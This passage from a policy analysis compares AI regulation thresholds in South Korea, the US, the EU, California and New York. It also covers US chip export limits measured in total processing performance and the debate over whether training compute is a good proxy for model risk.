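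A separate set of duties covers "high-impact" AI, a category that depends on the field in which people use a system, not on how much they use it. One system can fall under both sets of duties, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

The decree's numerical flows determine which foreign companies need a legal representative in the country. A company with no office in Korea must appoint one if it meets any of these conditions:

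- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year

Of the triggers in these four laws, the average number of daily users comes closest to measuring use. Unlike the EU's count of accounts, it falls when people stop using the service. But it responds slowly. A chatbot that launches in January and has five million Korean users by March won't meet the condition until the following year. The duty it triggers is also light: the company must appoint a representative to answer government inquiries and handle safety reports. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to appoint one at 30 million won, or about $21,000. For a company that only just meets the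 first condition, that is 0.003% of annual revenue. The government is deferring most fines for at least the first year.

### The United States federal government

No U.S. federal statute sets a threshold for AI models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and on very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (Mondaq, 2026). The state laws still use the 10²⁶ figure.

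Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), selects models by a capability test. It directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. A benchmark score behaves like a stock, and the definition doesn't include compute or users. As the order is worded, a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

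Outsiders don't know where the officials set the level. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework met its 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or which companies had seen it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the questions outsiders could not answer.

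The order is voluntary and rules out using its provisions to create a licensing requirement, but Conner describes the result as de facto licensing. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A developer can't look up a figure to find out whether its next model could be restricted in the same way.

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) first applies a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later modifications, and then sorts developers by revenue and AI spending. Over the preceding 36 months, a large frontier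 developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, while a very large one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a risk framework and hire an independent auditor every year. For very large developers, a licensed outside organization would also assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

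The 36-month total sums a flow, so it builds up like a stock, except that old months drop out. Because the bill applies its test on the first day of every month, the test would respond much faster than California's. The developer whose revenue grows by 20% a month would pass $50 million in April 2026. If it had also spent the $1 billion, it would count as large on 1 May, 20 months before California would treat it as large. The spending test covers development, training, modification, security and evaluation, but doesn't list the cost of running models for customers.

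Under the bill, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. They would have to consider improvements in algorithms, but if those improvements made a model trained with 10²⁵ operations dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to cover it. The European Commission has no such restriction.

The Great American AI Act draft uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would add a revenue threshold even to the basic definition of a frontier developer, which could exempt a company with a very large model but little revenue. Neither proposal was close to becoming law in the autumn. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have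 to be reintroduced.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Date or period | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, presumption | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Cumulative | Notify; evaluate and reduce systemic risk | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU, designation | Seven criteria weighed together, including 10,000 registered business users | Date of the decision | Evaluate and reduce systemic risk | As above |
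| California, frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | Cumulative, including planned training | Transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| California, large developer | More than 10²⁶ operations **and** revenue above $500 million | Preceding calendar year for revenue | Published risk framework, internal-use summaries | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | California's two tests | As in California | As in California, plus disclosure statement for large developers | Takes effect January 2027 |
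| South Korea, safety | More than 10²⁶ FLOP **and** state-of-the-art technology **and** potentially broad impact on rights | Cumulative for compute | Identify, assess and reduce risks | In force since January 2026, most fines deferred |
| South Korea, representative | 1 trillion won revenue **or** 10 billion won AI revenue **or** 1 million daily users | Previous year; its last three months for users | Appoint a local representative | In force since January 2026, most fines deferred |
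| US Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Cumulative | Report to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Order 14409 | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | Date of the test | None; early access is voluntary | Framework finished but unpublished |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10²⁶ operations **and** revenue above $50 million **and** $1 billion in AI spending | Preceding 36 months for money, tested monthly | Published risk framework, yearly audit | Bill |

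### Three invented developers

Alder has a large model and few users. It trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sells to 300 companies, some of them in the EU and Korea. It earned $60 million last year, all from AI, and has spent $2 billion on development in three years.

Birch has a small model, trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model has 40 million daily users, 2 million of them in Korea, and 50,000 registered business users in the EU. Birch earned $900 million last year.

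Cedar trained a model as large as Alder's, also for $2 billion, but has never released it. Cedar has no customers or revenue, and runs 100,000 agents around the clock on its own research. That is 72 million agent-hours a month. At the earlier rate of one serious error per million hours, Cedar should expect 72 serious errors a month.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk duties | Yes | Only if the Commission designates the model | Unclear |
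| California, frontier developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| California, large developer | No | No | No |
| South Korea, safety duties | Depends on the other two criteria | No | Probably not |
| South Korea, representative | Yes | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Yes | No | No |

New York's law would give the same results as California's, provided the developer has some connection with New York. Cedar's position in the EU is unclear because the Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses of a model, but also states that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk.

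California doesn't treat any of the three as large, because a developer must meet both the revenue test and the compute test. Alder and Cedar fail the first, and Birch fails the second. All three would be large if meeting either test were enough. As written, the revenue test spares Alder the heavier duties but can't bring in Birch, even if Birch's user base grows tenfold. The legislature partly intended this. In SB 53's opening findings, it says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but concedes that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

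A simple "or" would count any AI developer with a rich parent company as large, however weak its model. The EU avoids this by leaving the second route to the Commission's judgement, but this makes the outcome hard to predict for a company like Birch.

Cedar shows that revenue is only loosely related to how much a model is used. It has to report critical safety incidents in California, but it doesn't even have to publish a transparency report, because it never deploys the model. If a furniture chain with $800 million in yearly sales bought Cedar, Cedar would become a large frontier developer the next day, even though its agents were doing exactly what they did before, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliates. It would then have to publish a framework and send the state summaries of its internal-use assessments.

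### Are existing thresholds silent on inference?

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that compute thresholds "are silent on inference" and that no existing regime attaches an obligation to it. The evidence is a table of three instruments: the EU's AI Act, US Executive Order 14110 and a British code of practice. The order was no longer in force, as Ansari acknowledges in the table, and the code is not a statute. The table omits California, New York and South Korea.

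None of these laws counts the operations or tokens a developer uses to serve a finished model, whether per task or per day. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act comes closest to an exception, because it includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Developers produce such data by running a model, so the EU's total includes a little inference, but only as a step in training another model.

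Some obligations do attach to inference, so the broader claim that none do goes too far. California and New York require large developers to manage the risks of using models internally, which involves inference. South Korea counts daily users, and Annex XIII of the EU's Act requires the Commission to consider business users and end-users when it designates a model. Annex XIII is the clearest counterexample, but Ansari leaves it out of the table despite discussing the Act at some length.

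How well the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York makes up for the missing count of inference depends on token prices, because a developer can sell more tokens before reaching it when prices fall. A developer that earned all $500 million by selling tokens at $5 per million would have sold 10¹⁴ tokens in the year, or about 560 million agent-hours at the earlier rate of 180,000 tokens an hour. At 50 cents per million, the same revenue would correspond to 5.6 billion agent-hours. Use that nobody pays for doesn't count towards the threshold at all.

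Ansari is closer to the truth about automatic safety duties. Under these laws, heavy use alone requires a foreign company to appoint a representative in Korea and gives the European Commission a reason to examine a model. Heavy use doesn't require anyone to test that model for dangerous behaviour unless the Commission designates it.

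## Do chip rules limit a stock, a flow or a capacity?

The laws on advanced AI apply to models or their developers, while US export rules apply to the chips that train and run models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its limits count chips, weighted by how fast each one could run, rather than the operations the chips perform. The limits therefore apply either to a capacity or to the shipments that build it up.

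### How TPP measures a chip

The weighting is called total processing performance, or TPP. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* defines TPP as a chip's peak dense throughput multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Throughput is measured in trillions of operations per second, and "dense" means that the figure excludes the gain from skipping zeros, which can double a chip's advertised speed. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number.

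Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16). It performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same TPP (1,980 × 8), so a manufacturer can't change a chip's rating by quoting its speed at a different precision. But the same TPP corresponds to different speeds in FLOP/s at different precisions. A million TPP is 6.25 × 10¹⁶ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers.

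TPP also doesn't measure memory. A chip has to read the model's active weights to generate each token, so memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but reads its memory about 40% faster. A limit in TPP is the same for both chips even where the H200 can serve more users, and it would not capture part of the growth that Epoch AI found in the world's capacity to run agents.

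### Caps on accumulated shipments

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration announced in January 2025, would have set quotas on advanced chip exports to most of the world. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), it sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could get chips fairly freely, while China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries could expect to be refused. Exporters could send each of the remaining countries chips totaling 790 million TPP over a set period, which is equivalent to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances.

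This quota limited the accumulated inflow of chips to a country, which is close to limiting a stock. It wasn't quite a stock limit, because it excluded chips the country already owned and counted replacements for broken ones.

The same rule also limited flows and stocks. A buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. This limited a flow, so a buyer who used the full allowance for five years would have about 8,500 chips. The rule capped some approved companies' installed base in each country, which is a stock. It generally required a license to export a model's unpublished weights if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, and that total is also a stock.

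Approved companies from the United States and its close partners had no TPP limit, but they were limited in where they could put their chips. They could keep at most 25% of their computing power in middle-tier countries and at most 7% in any one of them. US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could install 70,000 in a single middle-tier country, which is more than that country's entire ordinary quota. If the company doubled its total, it could install 140,000 there.

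The Diffusion Rule had no practical effect on shipments. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, states that nobody ever enforced it.

### A limit that follows US sales

In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau, and began deciding them case by case. The change applies to chips, such as the H200, with both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

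One condition concerns quantity. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to show that:

TPP shipped to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to US customers

Exports of a chip to China and Macau are capped at half of US sales of the same product, counted from the first US sale to the date of the license application. If US customers had bought a million H200s by then, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau. Those chips would total 7.9 billion TPP, ten times the quota that the Diffusion Rule gave a middle-tier country. If US customers then bought another 200,000, the cap would rise by 100,000 for the next application. The cap can never fall, because past US sales stay in the total.

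The bureau says its conditions are meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A ratio of shipments does this only roughly, because it omits the chips that China makes and the chips that its companies rent abroad. But the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. As US buyers move to newer models, the ceiling for the H200 should level off at half of its final US sales total.

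The exporter also has to list remote users with ties to China, Russia and several other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the application. These conditions restrict who benefits from the chips but not how much computing the chips do.

### Why the installed stock keeps growing

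A limit on shipments restricts only the flow of new chips into the installed stock. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months. Suppose a country has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, buys another 20,000 this quarter and increases its purchases at that pace. If no chips wear out, its stock will reach about 1.25 million after three years of purchases. If an export rule froze purchases at 20,000 a quarter, the stock would still reach 340,000 in that time. If the rule immediately halved purchases to 10,000 a quarter, the stock would reach 220,000, more than twice its starting size.

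The stock eventually stops growing because chips wear out. If every chip lasts five years, steady purchases of 10,000 a quarter can sustain at most 200,000 working chips. A cap on shipments therefore also limits the stock, but the stock can take years to reach that limit, which depends on how long owners keep old chips running.

A fixed quota on accumulated shipments stops the growth unless officials renew it, but it becomes stricter every year relative to the rest of the world. The Diffusion Rule's 50,000 chips equal 0.25% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates companies had sold by the end of 2025. If quarterly sales kept doubling every nine months, they would be 16 times as high after three years, and the same quota would be a sixteenth as large relative to new sales.

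### Limiting the capacity that companies can rent

Counting shipments to China misses the chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International built data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

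The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, exporters need a license for any quantity, unless the chips are for a US-headquartered company and the exporter files the required reports.

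The 12 million figure is a capacity. Dividing it by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s, close to TechPowerUp's rounded figure of 750. TechPowerUp also puts the equivalent at 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, so as chips get faster, it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold.

A capacity and a length of time together give a maximum total. With 16-bit numbers, and chips running at 40% of their peak speed, the conversion is:

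- peak speed: 12,000,000 ÷ 16 × 10¹² = 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- actual speed: 0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- total over a year of 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds: about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A customer at the limit would need about 55 weeks to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, or about half as long with 8-bit numbers. Matching the training compute of Grok 4 would take the customer more than 50 years.

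The same chips could also be used for inference. The example model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so at this speed the chips could write 1.5 million tokens a second, enough for 30,000 agents working around the clock, or about 260 million agent-hours a year. The real number would probably be lower, because chips usually run further below their peak speed in inference than in training. Still, a limit that makes it hopeless to train a leading model on rented chips allows a large number of agents to run on a finished model. The bureau says it wants to prevent access to computing power at a level suited to training or running advanced models, but its threshold doesn't distinguish between the two.

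The threshold also does not account for how long a rental lasts. Renting 10,000 H100s for four weeks gives a customer about as many operations as renting 760 for a year, but only the four-week rental exceeds 12 million TPP. This makes more sense if the danger lies in finishing a big project quickly than if it lies in the total amount of computing.

### The cluster line in Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, also used a capacity threshold, but for reporting rather than licensing. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The reports had to include the cluster's location and computing power.

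With 16-bit numbers, reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s, or 1.6 billion TPP. The order didn't specify a bit length, so 50,000 H100s would have been enough with 8-bit numbers. TPP removes this ambiguity. At 40% utilization, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ FLOP, the order's threshold for reporting on a model, in 29 days. Officials could therefore have used the cluster threshold to identify where someone could train a reportable model within a month, but not whether anyone was doing so.

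The table converts each limit into H100s and into the operations those chips could perform in a year at 40% use with 16-bit numbers.

| Rule | What it counts | Line | H100s | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, country quota (rescinded) | Accumulated shipments | 790 million TPP | 50,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Diffusion Rule, yearly exception (rescinded) | Shipments per year to one buyer | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 | 2 × 10²⁵ for each year's chips |
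| January 2026 rule | Ratio of accumulated shipments | 50% of US total | Rises with US sales | No fixed figure |
| November 2026 rule | Capacity supplied to certain companies | 12 million TPP | 760 | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | Capacity of one cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

### Linked sites and split contracts

A limit on capacity has to specify which machines count together. Order 14110 counted machines in a single data center with fast connections between them. An owner with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites would have exceeded the threshold in total, but each site would have been below it if capacity was measured in 16-bit operations.

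The November rule is meant to prevent this kind of split. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the 12 million TPP can be at one data center or across "linked data centers", meaning facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But if a Chinese company rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centers, it would have a combined 111 million TPP without exceeding the limit at any site. Splitting the chips this way weakens the limit much more for inference than for training. The company could run a finished model by putting a copy at each site, but it would struggle to train one large model across them, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and connecting the sites for that purpose could make them linked.

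It is also unclear how the limit applies to several contracts at one site. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s there, each is below the limit, but together they use 79 million TPP. The bureau's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power supplied to "companies" and in another to "an entity", which suggest different answers about whether to add the companies' computing power together. A single company that rents through several resellers is easier to assess, because the rule covers indirect access and takes the ultimate parent into account, but the exporter or operator still has to find out who the real customer is.

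Lawyers and journalists also differ on what the total includes. TechPowerUp writes that it includes every accelerator in the facility, while Morrison Foerster and Wiley apply the limit to the computing power that the center provides to the companies in question. If a data center with 10,000 H100s rents 100 of them to a Chinese company, the total is 158 million TPP under the first reading and 1.6 million under the second. The second reading better fits the bureau's introduction, which refers to access to "a significant volume of computing power". Morrison Foerster nevertheless suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest. It also lists the threshold and how computing power is added up as key subjects for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

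The November rule, unlike a limit on shipments, also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data center begins supplying more than 12 million TPP to these companies years after it bought its chips, its owner or operator needs a license for the change of use. Centers that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get one or "face future export restrictions". A center that missed the deadline could lose access to new chips, but its existing ones would keep running.

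## How well does training compute identify risky models?

Laws with compute thresholds count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. These operations are harmless in themselves, so the count helps identify risky models only if models trained with more computation tend to be more dangerous. Researchers disagree about how strong that link is and how long it will last.

### The case for a first filter

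Two works with the main title *Training Compute Thresholds* defend such thresholds. Heim and Koessler (2024) call training compute the most suitable measure currently available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) largely agree in a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. Lennart Heim co-wrote both works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

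The main argument for compute thresholds is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Research on scaling laws has found that these models make smaller errors in predicting the next token, and models with smaller errors tend to do better at other tasks. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold mostly affects rich companies. Thresholds are also hard to evade, since a developer who uses less compute to stay below one generally ends up with a weaker model.

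Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the main training run, a developer would know whether a model will exceed a compute threshold. Nobody can test the model's capabilities that early.

Regulators can check a compute total calculated from parameters and tokens against an estimate based on the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they reach. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s. The 6ND rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which those chips would take about 68 days to perform at 40% of their peak speed. A regulator who knew the cluster's size and how long it had been busy could therefore check Meta's figure without seeing the model's design or data. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two.

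Such checks need the cooperation of whoever runs the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to verify them. Outsiders often have to infer compute from test scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Qwen-2.5 72B used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴.

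Heim and Koessler propose using training compute as an initial filter rather than a measure of risk. When a model exceeds the threshold, regulators find out about it and the developer has to study its dangers, for example by testing what it can do. The results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. They think a law could require some precautions from the start, as long as the developer may drop any that turn out to be unnecessary. They accept that capability tests and risk estimates track danger better than compute does, but these are much harder to carry out and come too late to serve as a first filter.

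### From compute to capability, and from capability to harm

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Ansari's summary of this line of criticism is that the relationship between compute and risk changes over time, and more compute does not always mean more risk. Capability also depends on what people do with a model after training, including how much inference compute they use on each task.

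Even at a single point in time, training compute correlates weakly with scores averaged over many tasks and has no reliable correlation with performance on any single task, according to Erben and colleagues. This is a serious weakness because some of the worst dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, come from particular skills. Training ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it, partly because the Act's annex lists biological sequences among the relevant kinds of input and output.

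The link from capability to harm is even weaker. A capability does less damage once people have built defences against it, and Erben and colleagues describe the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk as poorly understood. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute also gives some indication of exposure, because people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily. But this connection is loose, because developers also offer small versions of their models, which cost less to run and can easily attract more users. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o4-mini probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, while the larger o3 probably took more.

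Heim and Koessler grant that Hooker raises relevant challenges, but they reply that the critique misjudges the purpose of thresholds, since mistakes are acceptable in an initial filter if closer scrutiny follows. This is a good answer for harmless models above the threshold, because later tests can clear them and their developers lose only some time and money. It works poorly for dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach the stage at which the law would require testing. The EU can designate such models individually, but California and New York can bring models in only on the basis of compute.

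### One threshold, two aims

Legislators have to decide which models a compute threshold should catch. To catch every model with a given capability, they have to keep lowering the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute. They have to keep raising it if they want to catch only the most advanced models of the day, because the largest training runs keep growing.

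*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the speed of algorithmic progress by placing many models on one capability scale. Ten times as much training compute adds about 0.39 points. At constant compute, a year of better methods adds about 0.30 points, as much as a sixfold increase in compute would (10^(0.30/0.39) ≈ 6). The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of about six each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

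The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from December 2023. The table shows where the threshold would be if officials had adjusted it every year since, depending on their aim. The middle column uses an older estimate of slower progress, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute those models needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year.

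| December | Same capability, sixfold progress | Same capability, 2.7-fold progress | Frontier only, fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 4.6 × 10²² | 5.1 × 10²³ | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |

After three years, the lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 27,000. Leaving the threshold unchanged serves neither aim. Even with the slower estimate, a model trained today with just under 10²⁵ FLOP would match a 2023 model trained with almost 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about four times the compute of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of 2023. The new model would still not be presumed to pose systemic risk. Meanwhile, more and more models that are unremarkable for their time exceed the threshold.

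Nobody knows the rate of progress well enough to lower a threshold by formula. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of ninefold a year for the most efficient models, with a range from 3 to 40. Over three years, the threshold would fall by a factor of 27 at the low end of that range and 64,000 at the high end.

The rate also seems to depend on the size of the training run. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over about ten years, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain may have been only 20-fold for very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. At 2023 compute levels, 72% of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from one change, the switch from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. Heim and Koessler expect better algorithms to weaken a compute threshold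 gradually, but if progress is this concentrated, the threshold could also weaken in jumps.

Lowering the threshold also has a practical drawback. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train, and a threshold of 4.6 × 10²² FLOP would have covered all of them. Many would be older models that used their compute less efficiently and lack the capability in question, so the law would need a second condition, such as a development date, to exclude them. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort and use other rules for capabilities that have become cheap to develop. That suits a regulator with few staff, but a model that can help make a biological weapon is no safer when fifty companies can afford to train one, unless defences have improved.

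Arguments for raising the compute threshold are mostly about regulatory burden. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the hardware cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run falls by about 70% in three years, and much smaller companies begin to exceed the threshold. Heim and Koessler also argue that officials should raise a threshold if the models just above it turn out to pose little risk.

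### Counting the models above each line

In a list from about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models that it estimated had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and 22 more that might have. Only two had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. xAI's later Grok 4 is a third, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The true number above 10²⁶ was probably higher even when the list was made, because eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate, and Epoch AI rated only nine of the other estimates as high-precision.

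Forecasts are the best guide to the number at the end of 2026. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started with the total compute available for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40% of it to training models that would be released, and for later years 30%. They divided this training compute among models in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went into models that each used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

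| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's count of 33 in mid-2025 is almost exactly halfway between the forecasts for the ends of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts from investment in the largest training run and projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one.

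The agreement between the two forecasts is limited evidence of their accuracy because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which omits secret models and many obscure ones. Kumar and Manning tested their method by estimating the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every true count fell within the 90% interval. But they had fitted the method to data from those same years, so the test was easy to pass. The uncertainty can also be wide. Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models above 10²⁵ for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007.

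These figures also do not measure how many models EU law covers. Kumar and Manning note that some models are available only outside the EU and that image or video generators may not count as general-purpose models. However, companies that modify another developer's model could add to the total.

### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A law could set its threshold relative to the largest training run so far instead of at a fixed number. Kumar and Manning describe a threshold that would cover any new model whose training compute is within one order of magnitude of the largest existing model's. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% intervals run from about 6 to 35.

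Those 15 or so models are a flow of new releases, so the matching figure is the number of new models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. A relative threshold would therefore cut the new cases in 2028 by about two-thirds. Comparing the 15 with the 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 would overstate the cut as about nine-tenths, because the 165 is a stock of all models released up to then.

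Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the lower figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and then to review it twice a year. They also consider tying the threshold automatically to the largest known training run, but see several drawbacks. Developers would find it harder to plan, since a competitor's training run could change their duties. Leading companies could influence the threshold through what they disclose. The threshold would also not adjust for better algorithms.

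Epoch AI's mid-2025 list illustrates that last drawback. The largest training run on the list was Grok-3, so a threshold one order of magnitude lower would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six of the 25 models with numerical compute estimates would have exceeded it, including Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 2023 (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP) but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much more capable model from 2025 (3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP).

Incomplete disclosure is already a problem for compute thresholds. Grok 4, the largest known training run in mid-2026, used only about 10% more compute than Grok-3 had in February 2025, although Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute generally grows fivefold a year. Developers may well have trained larger models without publishing the figures. A threshold tied to public information would hardly have moved during that time, so a regulator would need confidential figures from every leading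 company.

A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ also soon goes out of date. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 7 models exceed it by the end of 2025 and 24 by the end of 2026, which is more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want to cover. Erben and colleagues lean towards having a permanent expert body reassess the threshold continuously. This would allow faster changes than reviews on fixed dates, but give developers less certainty.

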